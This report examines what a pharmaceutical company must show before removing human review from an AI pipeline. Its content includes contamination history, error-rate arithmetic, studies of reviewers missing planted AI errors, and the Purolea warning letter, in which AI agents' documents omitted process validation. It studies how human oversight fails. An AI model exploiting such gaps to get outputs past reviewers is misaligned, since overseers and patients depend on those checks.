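# Validating AI Pipelines That Act Without Human Review

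## Validation, drug manufacturing rules and AI that acts alone

Validation is documented evidence that a system does what its intended use requires, and keeps doing so. The intended use is a written statement of the task, inputs, users and limits. It has to come first, because nobody can show that a system works without saying what it is for. Drug makers have validated their processes since the 1970s because patients cannot see whether a tablet is sound, and laboratories destroy the tablets they test. *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million.

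Many companies that let AI make decisions keep a person to approve what the software proposes. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), describes a paradox in which human oversight helps the software improve, and the improvement increases the pressure to cut the oversight. When a company wants to remove the person, somebody has to decide what it must show first. Drug manufacturing is a useful case because its regulators have faced this decision before with simpler machines.

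### People in the loop, on the loop and out of it

A pipeline is a chain of automated steps that runs from input data to an action with real effects. For example, software that reads a loan application, scores it and pays out the money is a pipeline. A human checkpoint is a point where a person must review an output before the pipeline can continue.

People who write about AI oversight usually sort systems by what the person does. In the news site Forkast's glossary, an AI with a human "in the loop" works up to a decision point, then pauses until someone explicitly approves. Lenders use this for underwriting. With a human "on the loop", the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as in fraud detection. With a human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes directly. An example from datos.gob.es is a climate control system that adjusts a building's temperature from sensor readings.

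Only the arrangement with an approval step has a human checkpoint. Someone who monitors a drug plant's pipeline and notices a bad decision after the batch has shipped can start a recall, but can't prevent the shipment. The same pipeline can also fit more than one label. A supervisor who looks at one output in a thousand is on the loop for that output and out of the loop for the rest. For validation, the distinction that matters is therefore whether a person reviews an output before it takes effect.

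The question is harder for an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by planning steps and using tools such as databases or other software. Unlike a simple classifier, which turns one input into one label, an agent chooses which records to look up and in what order, and it may take a different route the next time it gets the same input. An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its steps, including searches, tool calls and hand-offs.

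*VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, explains why the trajectory matters using the example of a system that ranks hospitals as sites for a clinical trial. One component correctly extracts the requirements from the trial plan, and another correctly retrieves each hospital's enrolment history. But the hand-off between them omits the hospitals' current capacity, so the ranking is misleading even though it looks reasonable and each component did its job. *VITAL* proposes validating the trajectory along with the final output. Computerised system validation (CSV), the established method for software in drug companies, developed around scripted tests with one expected output per input, and its designers did not have agents in mind.

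Engineers also distinguish verification, which shows that the builders made the system as they intended, from validation, which shows that the system performs acceptably in its intended use. Suppose a specification requires software to mark every incident report containing the word "sterile" as high risk. Testers feed it 1,000 reports and it marks every one that contains the word, so verification succeeds. The company then installs it at a plant that only packs finished tablets into boxes, where a serious incident is a wrong label and nobody writes "sterile" in reports. The software still meets its specification, but it fails validation because it marks none of the plant's serious incidents as high risk.

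### The vocabulary of drug manufacturing

Good manufacturing practice, or GMP, is the body of legal and regulatory rules for making medicines. In the US it is often called CGMP, with the "C" standing for "current", because equipment that was the best available 20 years ago may no longer be good enough. US law classes a drug made in breach of GMP as "adulterated" even when, as FDA explains, there may be nothing wrong with the drug itself. GMP belongs to a wider family of rules called "GxP", in which the x stands for the activity. Clinical trials, laboratory studies and distribution each have their own good practice rules.

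Manufacturers make medicines in batches and keep a batch record for each one, showing what staff and machines did to it and what the tests found. A deviation is a recorded departure from an approved manufacturing procedure or limit. Even a brief event can qualify. In its guidance on filling sterile products, FDA counts any power interruption, "however momentary", as a deviation if it could affect quality. Staff assess how serious each deviation is, investigate it, and decide on corrective and preventive action (CAPA) to remove the cause and keep the problem from recurring or appearing elsewhere.

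The quality unit is the part of a drug company with the legal duty to approve or reject procedures, materials and batches. The European Union also requires a Qualified Person, a named individual who must certify each batch before the company can release it.

### How contaminated infusions led to validation

Between October 1970 and 1 March 1971, eight hospitals in seven US states recorded 150 bloodstream infections with unusual bacteria in patients on intravenous drips. Nine of the infections were fatal. All eight hospitals bought their fluids from Abbott Laboratories, which supplied about 45% of the US market. The Center for Disease Control's *Nosocomial Bacteremias Associated with Intravenous Fluid Therapy* (1971) describes the outbreak, and a 1997 note to the reissued text gives the cause.

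Abbott had been phasing in a new bottle cap since about March 1970. The old cap had a disc of natural red rubber that had protected patients by chance, because it was antibacterial against the two species in the outbreak. Both species were abundant in the plants, where they fed on spilled sugar solution. As bottles cooled after sterilisation, the caps drew in bacteria, which survived under the new synthetic liner.

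Finished-product testing did not catch this. In January 1971, after the first hospital reports, FDA inspectors reviewed the sterility tests and control records at both Abbott plants and found no deficiencies, according to a 1976 report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditors of the US Congress. In March and April, inspectors returned to inspect the factories as a whole. They listed 147 questionable conditions and practices at one plant. At the other, GAO found, staff took their sterility samples straight after sterilisation, before several later production steps, so no test covered what those steps did to the bottles.

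Better sampling alone would not have solved the problem. If a share *p* of the bottles is contaminated and the laboratory tests *n* bottles at random, the probability that none of the tested bottles is contaminated is (1 − *p*)^*n*. CDC eventually grew the outbreak bacteria from the fluid in 13 of 1,825 bottles, or 0.7%. At that rate, a test of 20 bottles passes the lot about 87% of the time, even if the laboratory never overlooks a contaminated bottle. At a rate of 0.1%, FDA calculates, the lot passes 98% of the time. The two-step sampling scheme then in force performed worse than a plain 20-bottle test, missing 98% of lots contaminated at a rate of 1%. To have a 95% chance of detecting contamination at a rate of 0.7%, a laboratory would have to use up more than 400 bottles from every lot. Proving a lot entirely sterile would mean destroying all of it, so FDA relies primarily on validating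 the process and treats the sterility test as support.

The number of people harmed by the caps remains uncertain. Hospitals reported 412 cases and 50 deaths. Abbott called those figures indefensible, and FDA officials cautioned that the deaths were associated with the products but not proven to be caused by them. The later estimate in the 1997 note is much higher, at 2,000 to 8,000 infections.

Abbott was not the only company in trouble. In 1973 Cutter Laboratories recalled infusions from a plant that had switched to a new sterilisation cycle without proving that it worked. In Britain five patients died after receiving contaminated dextrose at Devonport Hospital. The health secretary told Parliament that the committee of inquiry blamed human failings at the manufacturer, "ranging from simple carelessness to poor management of men and plant" (Hansard, 1972).

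An expert committee set up under an FDA contract concluded that end-product testing was inadequate and that companies also had to monitor the sterility of the manufacturing process. Two FDA officials, Ted Byers and Bud Loftus, generally get the credit for bringing the word "validation" to the industry. According to Schmidt, it at first covered only the sterilisation process, aseptic operations and the water that went into the product. In June 1976 FDA proposed special GMP rules for infusions. The agency never finalised them, but they set out formal requirements for validating critical steps such as sterilisation (Pharmaceutical Technology, 2018).

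By 1978 FDA had a general definition of a validated process as one "proved to do what it purports or is represented to do", quoted in Gorsky's *A Brief History Of Parenteral Process Validation* (2020). The proof was to come from data, preferably starting in development and continuing into production. A 1987 guideline instead emphasized "documented evidence", which many companies took to mean that they should make three good batches, file the paperwork and stop. Gorsky, who spent three decades in the industry, recalls that these companies saw validation as a "necessary evil" and that problems during the three batches often caused no alarm. In *Process Validation* (2011), FDA returned to the longer view, with evidence collected from process design through commercial production. FDA also stated the lesson of the infusions in general terms, that inspection and testing alone cannot adequately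 assure quality.

Human review of AI output is only partly comparable to finished-product testing, so that lesson does not apply directly. A sterility test can miss contamination because it samples 20 bottles out of thousands, whereas a human reviewer at a checkpoint sees every output. If human review has a similar weakness, it must come from the limits of what a person can learn from one output at a time.

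### A constructed example: 5,000 deviation reports

This example and its figures are invented. A drug maker records 5,000 deviations a year, about 20 each working day, and 500 of them are truly high risk. An AI pipeline reads each report, classifies the deviation, orders the follow-up, and holds or releases the batch. A member of the quality unit currently approves each classification before the pipeline continues. The company wants to remove that human checkpoint.

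Calling those 500 "truly high risk" assumes that experts with the full records and plenty of time would agree on them. Plants seldom have such a panel, and competent assessors disagree about individual cases.

The pipeline can make two kinds of error. It can miss a high-risk deviation by treating it as minor, which may release a batch that harms someone. It can also raise a false alarm and hold a sound batch, which costs money and may cause a shortage if the medicine is scarce. Overall accuracy counts both errors the same, so a pipeline that called every deviation minor would still be 90% accurate. A pipeline that is 99% accurate makes 50 errors a year here. Those could all be false alarms, which would make staff investigate 50 harmless deviations more than they needed to, or all misses, which would let through one high-risk deviation in ten.

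The scoring method of Burugupalli and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much evidence such a pipeline would need. They rate an agent's autonomy from 1 to 10, then multiply by factors for how hard its actions are to reverse, how hard its workings are to inspect, and how directly it affects patients. An agent that carries out pre-approved actions rates 7. With factors of 1.5 for an action that is difficult to reverse, 1.0 for a fully logged system and 3.0 for a safety-critical action, the score is 7 × 1.5 × 1.0 × 3.0 = 31.5. That falls in their "very high" band, but a separate rule for safety-critical agents at this level of autonomy raises it to the top band, "critical". They call the multipliers illustrative and built the method for clinical development, so a factory would have to recalibrate it. The factory could keep, without recalibration, their practice of assigning the score before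 counting any controls and treating human review as a control that itself needs validating. Removing the reviewer would then leave the score at 31.5 but change the residual error, meaning the errors that remain after every check and take effect in the world.

A real case resembles this example. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, published in November 2026, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a European client whose AI tool read incident descriptions, asked the person reporting a few questions, and proposed a risk class and the content of the CAPA. The quality team approved every classification. A periodic review then compared the sites and found that the tool had always rated one site's deviations medium or low. The tool had been trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool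 searched each report for familiar words such as "sterile" and never rated an event above medium if it found none. Some of the events it rated too low were high risk.

Bhandari gives no counts, and one consultant's story about an unnamed client cannot show how common such failures are. But it does show how human review can miss an error. Each classification looked plausible to the person approving it, and the pattern became visible only when someone compared a few months of results outside the approval step. The European Data Protection Supervisor makes the general point in EDPS (2025) that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

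Proposed European rules on AI in drug manufacturing would bar large language models from all critical GMP uses. Pharmaceutical Online reported that the rules were still a draft on 4 November 2026. For pipelines that the rules do allow, the company in the example cannot assume that its present arrangement is safe and measure the AI against perfection. It needs to know how many of the 500 high-risk deviations the pipeline misses and how many of those misses the reviewer catches. It also needs reason to believe that both numbers will hold next year, at another site and after the next software update. It must then decide what evidence on these points would justify letting the pipeline release a batch that nobody has looked at.

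## What a human checkpoint does

The member of the quality unit who approves each deviation classification catches some of the pipeline's errors and delays the batch until she has looked at the report. Her approval also records that a person judged the case and gives the company someone who is responsible for the decision. A company that removes the checkpoint loses all four of these functions, although software can replace some more easily than others.

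### Catching errors

Two rates determine how many errors get past a checkpoint. The model's miss rate, *m*, is the share of truly high-risk deviations that the pipeline rates too low. The reviewer's catch rate, *d*, is the share of those misses that she notices and corrects. Together they give the residual error:

residual error = *m* × (1 − *d*)

The constructed example has 500 truly high-risk deviations a year. If *m* is 4%, the pipeline misses 20 of them. A reviewer with a *d* of 60% catches 12 of those and lets 8 through, leaving a residual error of 1.6%. Without the reviewer, the pipeline's miss rate would have to fall from 4% to 1.6% to keep the residual error the same.

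That target depends on how good the reviewer is. If she catches only 20% of the misses, 16 get through, and a pipeline with a miss rate of 3.2% could replace her without any loss. A company that has never measured *d* doesn't know which target applies. It can measure *d* as experimenters do, by planting known errors among the real reports and counting how many the reviewer catches, provided it removes the ones she misses before they affect a batch.

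The formula leaves out the errors a reviewer can add by overruling the pipeline when it has correctly rated a deviation as high risk. If she overrules 1% of the 480 correct ratings, she creates about 5 new misses, and the total rises from 8 to 13. At 2.5% she creates 12, as many as she catches, so her review no longer reduces the number of misses.

A single average for *d* can also hide large differences in how often the reviewer catches misses. Suppose that 5 of the 20 misses come from a packaging site, where she catches none, and that she catches 80% of the other 15. She catches 12 of the 20, so the company still measures 60%, even though every missed deviation at the packaging site takes effect.

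The quality team at Sachin Bhandari's client approved an AI tool's low risk ratings for a packaging site one after another. In the constructed example, nine in ten deviations are not high risk, so a reviewer would expect any single rating to be low. But if 10% of a site's deviations are truly high risk, the chance that 50 consecutive ones include none is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Such a run is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove an error, because the site might be safer than the others.

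Bhandari writes in Pharmaceutical Online that his client tightened its change control after the periodic review exposed the pattern. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it was not trained on.

### How well people review AI output

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues pooled published experiments and found that, on average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone. A company can't tell from this result which one to drop, since the better one could be the person or the AI, and the models have changed a great deal since then.

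Newer experiments examine more closely how people respond to wrong advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

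The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial didn't measure how well they would have done alone. An earlier simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals compared performance with and without AI. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, correct advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. A reviewer who sees the pipeline's rating first may therefore miss a high-risk deviation that she would have recognised on her own.

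Some experiments allow a rough estimate of *d*. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors among an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors when the AI was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. They also often recognised a problem without changing their own rating, and at a checkpoint, recognising a problem doesn't stop an error unless it changes the reviewer's decision.

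In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experienced radiologists did better than inexperienced ones when given wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly and the very experienced ones 45.5%.

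If these rates applied to the 20 missed deviations in the constructed example, the results would be as follows.

| Reviewers | Wrong outputs caught (*d*) | Misses that take effect, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed example | 60% | 8 |
| Very experienced radiologists (*Augmentation or erosion*) | 45.5% | 11 |
| Education experts (*EduPanel*) | 44% | 11 |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (*Augmentation or erosion*) | 24.8% | 15 |
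| Inexperienced radiologists (*Augmentation or erosion*) | 19.8% | 16 |

None of these groups reached the 60% assumed in the example. But deviation reports are different from mammograms and teaching videos, and people doing their own jobs may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend, while the other four all used experts on tasks that suited their work. Staff in a quality unit are more like those experts than the crowdworkers, although the radiologists were experts too.

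The extra work that follows a disagreement can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing. A reviewer who changes a rating from minor to high risk usually starts an investigation, which makes work for herself and her colleagues. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this effect on 2,784 people who checked suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. They varied three things: whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong, whether participants had to supply a correction when they flagged an error, and whether accurate work earned a bonus. Participants who had to supply corrections accepted more wrong suggestions. The bonus had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was a participant's attitude to AI, with sceptics catching errors more reliably than enthusiasts.

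This suggests that a company would gain more from making disagreement easy than from paying reviewers to be careful. Another option is to show reviewers where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians in which half of the AI recommendations again contained planted errors. One group also saw the AI's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. Three other AI models produced the ratings, so the improvement came partly from an automated check as well as from human attention.

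### Reviewing agents and rare errors

A reviewer has more to check in an agent's work than in a single rating. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that produced code. They tested the code and looked at its results, but when a defect caused no visible error, they did not run the particular check that would have revealed it. Some saw relevant evidence and misread it. Their success at finding defects varied widely between tasks while their confidence barely changed, so asking reviewers how sure they feel can't replace measuring *d*.

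Showing people the agent's trajectory does not solve the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People who read a long list of its steps, with summaries in between, missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

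*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch agents' errors, and that people have to supervise an agent while it works. For the deviation pipeline, that would mean checking which past cases the agent looked up and what it passed from one step to the next, as well as the final rating. If each report had five such steps, the reviewer would go from 20 checks a day to 100 and would probably give each one less attention.

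Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as a paradox, because people come to trust an accurate system and are then less likely to notice when it fails. If so, the most capable systems would be the hardest to supervise.

There is an economic reason to expect the same thing. In the model used in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a full check is worthwhile only if the error rate is higher than the cost of the check divided by the cost of an error that escapes. In one experiment, a full check took 27 minutes and an escaped error wasted 600, so checking everything was worthwhile only above an error rate of 4.5%. The reviewer, an AI model, checked more when the researchers told it that errors were more common, but it did not follow the theory exactly.

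Suppose a full check of a deviation report takes 30 minutes, and each high-risk deviation that escapes does the company as much harm as losing 500 hours of work. Checking every report is then worthwhile if more than 0.1% of reports, or 5 in 5,000, hide a miss. At 20 misses a year, the checks are clearly worthwhile. If a better model cuts the misses to 4, the checks are no longer worthwhile by this calculation, and a reviewer with other work to do has a reason to skim. Harm to patients may justify counting each escaped error as much more than 500 hours, which would make checking worthwhile at lower error rates.

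A fall in *d* can cancel an improvement in the model. Suppose a software update cuts the misses from 20 to 10. The reviewer now sees one about every five weeks, and she catches 20% of them instead of 60%. Eight get through, the same number as before the update. A catch rate the company measured with last year's model may therefore be wrong for this year's.

### Whether weak review is worse than none

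Some critics think that weak review does more harm than good because it changes how everyone else behaves. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes an expert who complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody looks over its work. Developers may then test the model less. The draft European rules on AI in drug manufacturing would allow less testing, provided that the company monitors the reviewer's performance as it would any other manual process.

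The effect can outweigh what the reviewer catches. Suppose a company without a reviewer would insist on a miss rate of 4%, or 20 misses a year. Because it has a reviewer, it accepts a pipeline with a miss rate of 6%, or 30 misses. If she catches 20% of them, 24 get through, 4 more than with the stricter standard and no reviewer. She would have to catch a third of the misses to bring the number down to 20.

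Defenders of review can reply that even a weak reviewer removes some errors. If the pipeline's miss rate stays at 4% and the reviewer catches one miss in ten, 18 misses take effect instead of 20. Preventing two errors that would each affect a patient or a batch may well justify the reviewer's salary.

Amin (2026), in *Building Regulatory Confidence with Human-in-the-Loop AI in Paperless GMP Validation*, describes a small drug-manufacturing pilot that compared ways of classifying the severity of 120 old deviation records. People working alone agreed with the consensus of quality assurance staff 82% of the time. With an AI classifier and expert review, agreement rose to 90%, and serious misclassifications fell by 24%. Removing the human review raised the share of work that staff had to redo by about 9 percentage points.

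Amin's pilot also measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.71 for people alone, 0.74 for the AI alone and about 0.85 for the two together, so here the combination beat both. But the test of the AI alone used only 30 deviation records. The pilot also took the consensus of quality staff as the correct answer, so it would not have detected an error that all of them shared, which is the kind Bhandari's client missed.

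The two sides disagree mainly about whether *m* stays fixed. If it does, even a weak reviewer will reduce the number of misses, provided she rarely overrules correct high-risk ratings. Review becomes harmful when the company lowers its standard for the pipeline because it is relying on a reviewer whose effectiveness it has not measured. A company can guard against this by setting the required miss rate as if there were no reviewer. It can also let her raise a risk rating on her own but require a second opinion before she lowers one. That rule leads to more false alarms because it makes ratings that are too high harder to correct.

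### Delay

US drug rules deliberately make manufacturers wait for approval. *Testing and approval or rejection of components, drug product containers, and closures*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires a manufacturer to keep each lot of ingredients out of use until the quality unit releases it. *Production record review*, also in the eCFR, requires the quality unit to review and approve the production records before a batch leaves. In Europe, an uncertified batch must stay at the manufacturing site or travel under quarantine to another approved site.

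A delay can prevent harm even if the reviewer notices nothing. Suppose the pipeline rates a deviation as minor on Monday, and on Tuesday the laboratory finds bacteria in a sample from the same production line. The company can cancel the shipment if the batch is still waiting for approval, but has to recall it if the pipeline released it on Monday.

The reviewer's pace also limits how much damage a fault can do. If a bad software update arrives when 400 deviations are waiting, an unreviewed pipeline might misclassify all of them and release the batches within an hour. With a reviewer who gets through 20 a day, at most 20 of those decisions take effect on the first day, and somebody may notice the fault during the several weeks it would take to review the rest.

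Software can reproduce most of this without a person. A company could make the pipeline wait 48 hours before each release and cap the number of releases per day, but it would give up some of the speed that made automation attractive. Work can also get faster with a human checkpoint in place. In Amin's pilot, AI assistance cut the time for a cycle of writing, review and approval by 32%, and experts still approved the results.

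### A record of judgement

A reviewer's approval is evidence that a particular person considered a case and accepted the result. When a batch fails its specifications or has an unexplained discrepancy, US rules also require a written record of the investigation, including its conclusions and follow-up. If a question comes up two years later, an inspector can ask the signers what they knew and why they decided as they did. A pipeline can log its steps and generate a reason for each rating, but the log doesn't show that anyone who knows the plant agreed with that reason.

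Approvals also provide data about the model. The experts in Amin's pilot had to accept, modify or reject each suggestion and add a comment. In one part of the pilot, the AI proposed tests for 180 software requirements. The experts accepted its first choice 63% of the time, edited it 28% and rejected it 9%. A company can use figures like these to find its tool's weaknesses while the tool is in use.

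In the constructed example, the reviewer corrects 12 missed deviations a year. If the company knows that she catches 60%, it can infer that the pipeline misses about 20. If *m* doubles to 8% and her catch rate stays the same, she will correct 24, and the company can see that something has changed. Without her, misses could double and the pipeline's records would look the same until a complaint or a failed test revealed the problem. To replace this signal, the company would have to keep experts reviewing a sample of decisions after the pipeline has acted on them.

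However, the record's value depends on the quality of the review, and a signature after three seconds looks the same as one after an hour's study. Bhandari's client had a full set of approvals for ratings that were wrong.

### Who is responsible for a batch

In US law, eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit* gives a drug company's quality unit the responsibility and authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels, materials in production and finished drugs. The unit may also review production records to check that no errors occurred, or that staff fully investigated any that did. It must approve or reject every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The company must put these duties in writing and follow them.

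Under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), a Qualified Person must personally ensure before certifying a batch that the manufacturing licence permits the certification, that the company has met any extra national requirements, and that a register records the certification. The company must keep that record available to the authorities for at least five years.

Annex 16 then lists 21 further points that the Qualified Person must ensure are met, though she may delegate the work to trained staff or third parties. For example, production and testing must remain in the validated state, and investigations of the batch must have gone far enough to support certification. Under Annex 16, the Qualified Person will need to rely on the company's quality system, but she should have continuing assurance that this reliance is well founded and know about any deviation that could affect compliance.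 The company that holds the marketing authorisation remains ultimately responsible for the medicine's safety, quality and efficacy over its lifetime.

In the constructed example, the company's Qualified Person therefore does not have to classify each of the 5,000 deviations herself. She could rely on a system to do it if she has good grounds to trust that system. But the final step of the pipeline, releasing the batch, cannot take effect in the European Union until she has certified the batch.

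### The Purolea warning letter

Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, shows what can happen when a company has these duties and nobody able to carry them out. It made homeopathic drugs, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes, and investigators inspected it from 28 to 30 October 2025. FDA's *Warning Letter Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), dated 2 April, lists insects, filth, leaves and clutter in several areas, and a loading dock door that opened the manufacturing area directly to the outside.

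The company had released finished products without testing them for microbes. It had not adequately tested its ingredients and had relied on suppliers' certificates without checking that the suppliers' tests were reliable. Its quality unit had not made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. FDA also classed the shingles and herpes products as unapproved new drugs.

The owner told the investigators that she had used AI agents to help the company comply with FDA regulations. The agents had written drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how staff make each product. FDA said that the company had to review such documents for accuracy and compliance, and that by not doing so it broke the rule requiring its quality unit to approve procedures and specifications. The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed drugs without validating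 its manufacturing process. According to FDA's letter, the owner replied that she had not known about this requirement because the AI agent "never told [her] it was required".

Purolea had already stopped making drugs, but FDA wrote that if it resumed and used AI for GMP work, an authorised person from the quality unit would have to review and clear whatever an AI agent produced or recommended. FDA also told the company to hire a qualified consultant for a full audit and asked how it would verify the products still on the market.

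In *What the Purolea Warning Letter Really Means for AI in Medtech*, Etienne Nichols (2026) argues that Purolea had no functioning quality unit and had tried to fill the gap with AI. In his view, the findings about AI all follow from that failure, and a perfectly designed agent would have produced the same outcome. Nichols works for Greenlight Guru, which sells quality management software, so he has a commercial interest in persuading companies to improve their quality systems. But the inspection findings support him, because they include problems that can occur without AI, such as insects in the factory and the release of untested products.

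Kalie Richardson, a lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. She said the problem was that nobody reviewed the AI drafts and nobody at the company knew enough to recognise what was wrong with them. She did not think FDA objected to drafting documents with AI. Adding an approval button would not have helped Purolea, because a reviewer who doesn't know that process validation exists cannot notice that a procedure omits it, so the reviewer's *d* for such errors would be zero.

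In *What You're Not Told by AI*, on the blog of the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, Hubmayr calls the Purolea letter FDA's first GMP warning letter to cite inappropriate use of AI. He attributes the failure to automation bias, in which people scrutinise polished documents less. That explanation fits the facts poorly, because nobody at Purolea reviewed the documents. The facts better support his other point, that FDA applied an existing standard to AI and that the quality unit cannot hand its accountability to software.

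The scope of FDA's demand is less clear. The agency made it in a warning letter to one company with severe failings, and a warning letter does not create a new rule for other companies. FDA's examples were procedures and specifications, which a company writes once and uses many times. But the phrase "any output or recommendations" would also cover 5,000 deviation ratings a year. A US manufacturer that let an AI agent classify deviations without review would have to explain why the demand did not apply to its pipeline.

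### Approving decisions and answering for a process

A person who approves a decision looks at one output and lets it take effect. The person who answers for the whole process decides what the pipeline may do, accepts the evidence that it works, watches its results over time and can stop it. They are responsible for its errors, even in outputs they never saw. One person can hold both roles.

Purolea's owner was responsible for every document the AI agents wrote but approved them without meaningful review. Conversely, a junior reviewer may approve 20 ratings a day without the authority to change the model or see results from other sites. If the company blames her when a high-risk deviation gets through, it has put responsibility on the person with the least control over the error rate.

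The Qualified Person has some of each role. She certifies batches one at a time, but relies on a system that other people run for most of the facts behind each certificate. A company that removes the checkpoint for deviation ratings would need someone with similar responsibility for the pipeline. That person would have to know *m*, see trends by site, and be able to restore human review when the figures get worse. Taking general responsibility for the pipeline would not fulfill the separate US duty to approve production records before release.

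Two broader European laws also deal with human involvement. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their outputs and stop them (European Commission, *Article 14*). It does not generally require a person to approve each output, though for some biometric identification two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the high-risk obligations apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, in areas such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018 and restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.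 EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes it as a prohibition with limited exceptions, which the European Commission has proposed to loosen. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but had yet to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing article remains in force. A pipeline that only classifies manufacturing deviations would normally fall outside both articles.

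## How pharmaceutical rules define validation

The GMP rules on software apply to a pipeline that classifies manufacturing deviations. In Europe the main text is the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), which took effect on 30 June 2011 and covers every computerised system that a manufacturer uses in GMP work. European inspectors have since drafted a longer replacement with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), through which drug inspectorates in many countries align their standards. PIC/S's *Annex 11*, the consultation draft of July 2025, describes each stage of validation in more detail, but the 2011 text is still in force.

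The 2011 version defines a computerised system as only software and hardware, while the draft also includes the procedures that trained staff carry out around them. Under the draft's definition, the reviewer who approves each deviation rating is part of the validated system, so removing her changes that system even if the software stays the same.

### Computerised system validation, step by step

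CSV begins with the intended use. In the constructed example, the company might state that the pipeline rates the risk of deviation reports from its sterile plants and that the quality unit approves each rating. That statement excludes using the pipeline at the packaging site or letting a rating take effect without approval. To use the pipeline in either way, the company has to rewrite the statement and gather evidence for the new version.

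The company derives testable requirements from the intended use. For example, the pipeline might be required never to release a batch with an open high-risk deviation, and to record which version of the model produced each rating. A supplier may write the requirements for a product it sells, but under the PIC/S draft the manufacturer still has to review, correct and take ownership of them. Staff link every test to the requirement it covers, and an unlinked test does not count as evidence. The links help staff find requirements that nobody has tested, but not requirements that nobody thought of, such as one for packaging sites.

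A risk assessment then determines how much testing each requirement needs. Staff consider how a function could fail, what the failure would do to the medicine or the patient, and whether anyone would notice in time. The position of a logo on a printed report needs almost no testing, while the function that releases batches needs a great deal. Where possible, engineers change the design to remove the risk, for example by making the pipeline hold every batch whenever it loses its connection to the laboratory database.

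Manufacturers usually test in three stages. Installation qualification shows that staff have installed and configured the right components. For the pipeline, these would include the approved model version and the correct site codes. Operational qualification shows that each function works across its intended range, at its limits and when something goes wrong. Testers might submit an empty report, a report that describes two events, or a request to release a batch that is on hold. Performance qualification shows that the whole process works under real conditions, with ordinary reports, trained staff and written procedures.

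If the reviewer approves ratings during performance qualification, the results describe her and the pipeline together. Suppose 125 high-risk deviations occur during this stage, which the company runs for three months. The pipeline misses 5 and the reviewer catches 3 of them, so the company records a residual error of 2 in 125, or 1.6%. Without her, the pipeline would have missed all 5, or 4%. The company can use the trial as evidence for unreviewed operation only if it also kept the model's original ratings.

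The manufacturer approves the system for use after completing and reporting the tests. PIC/S would also allow conditional approval with some criteria unmet if a documented assessment shows that the gaps will not affect product quality, patient safety or data integrity.

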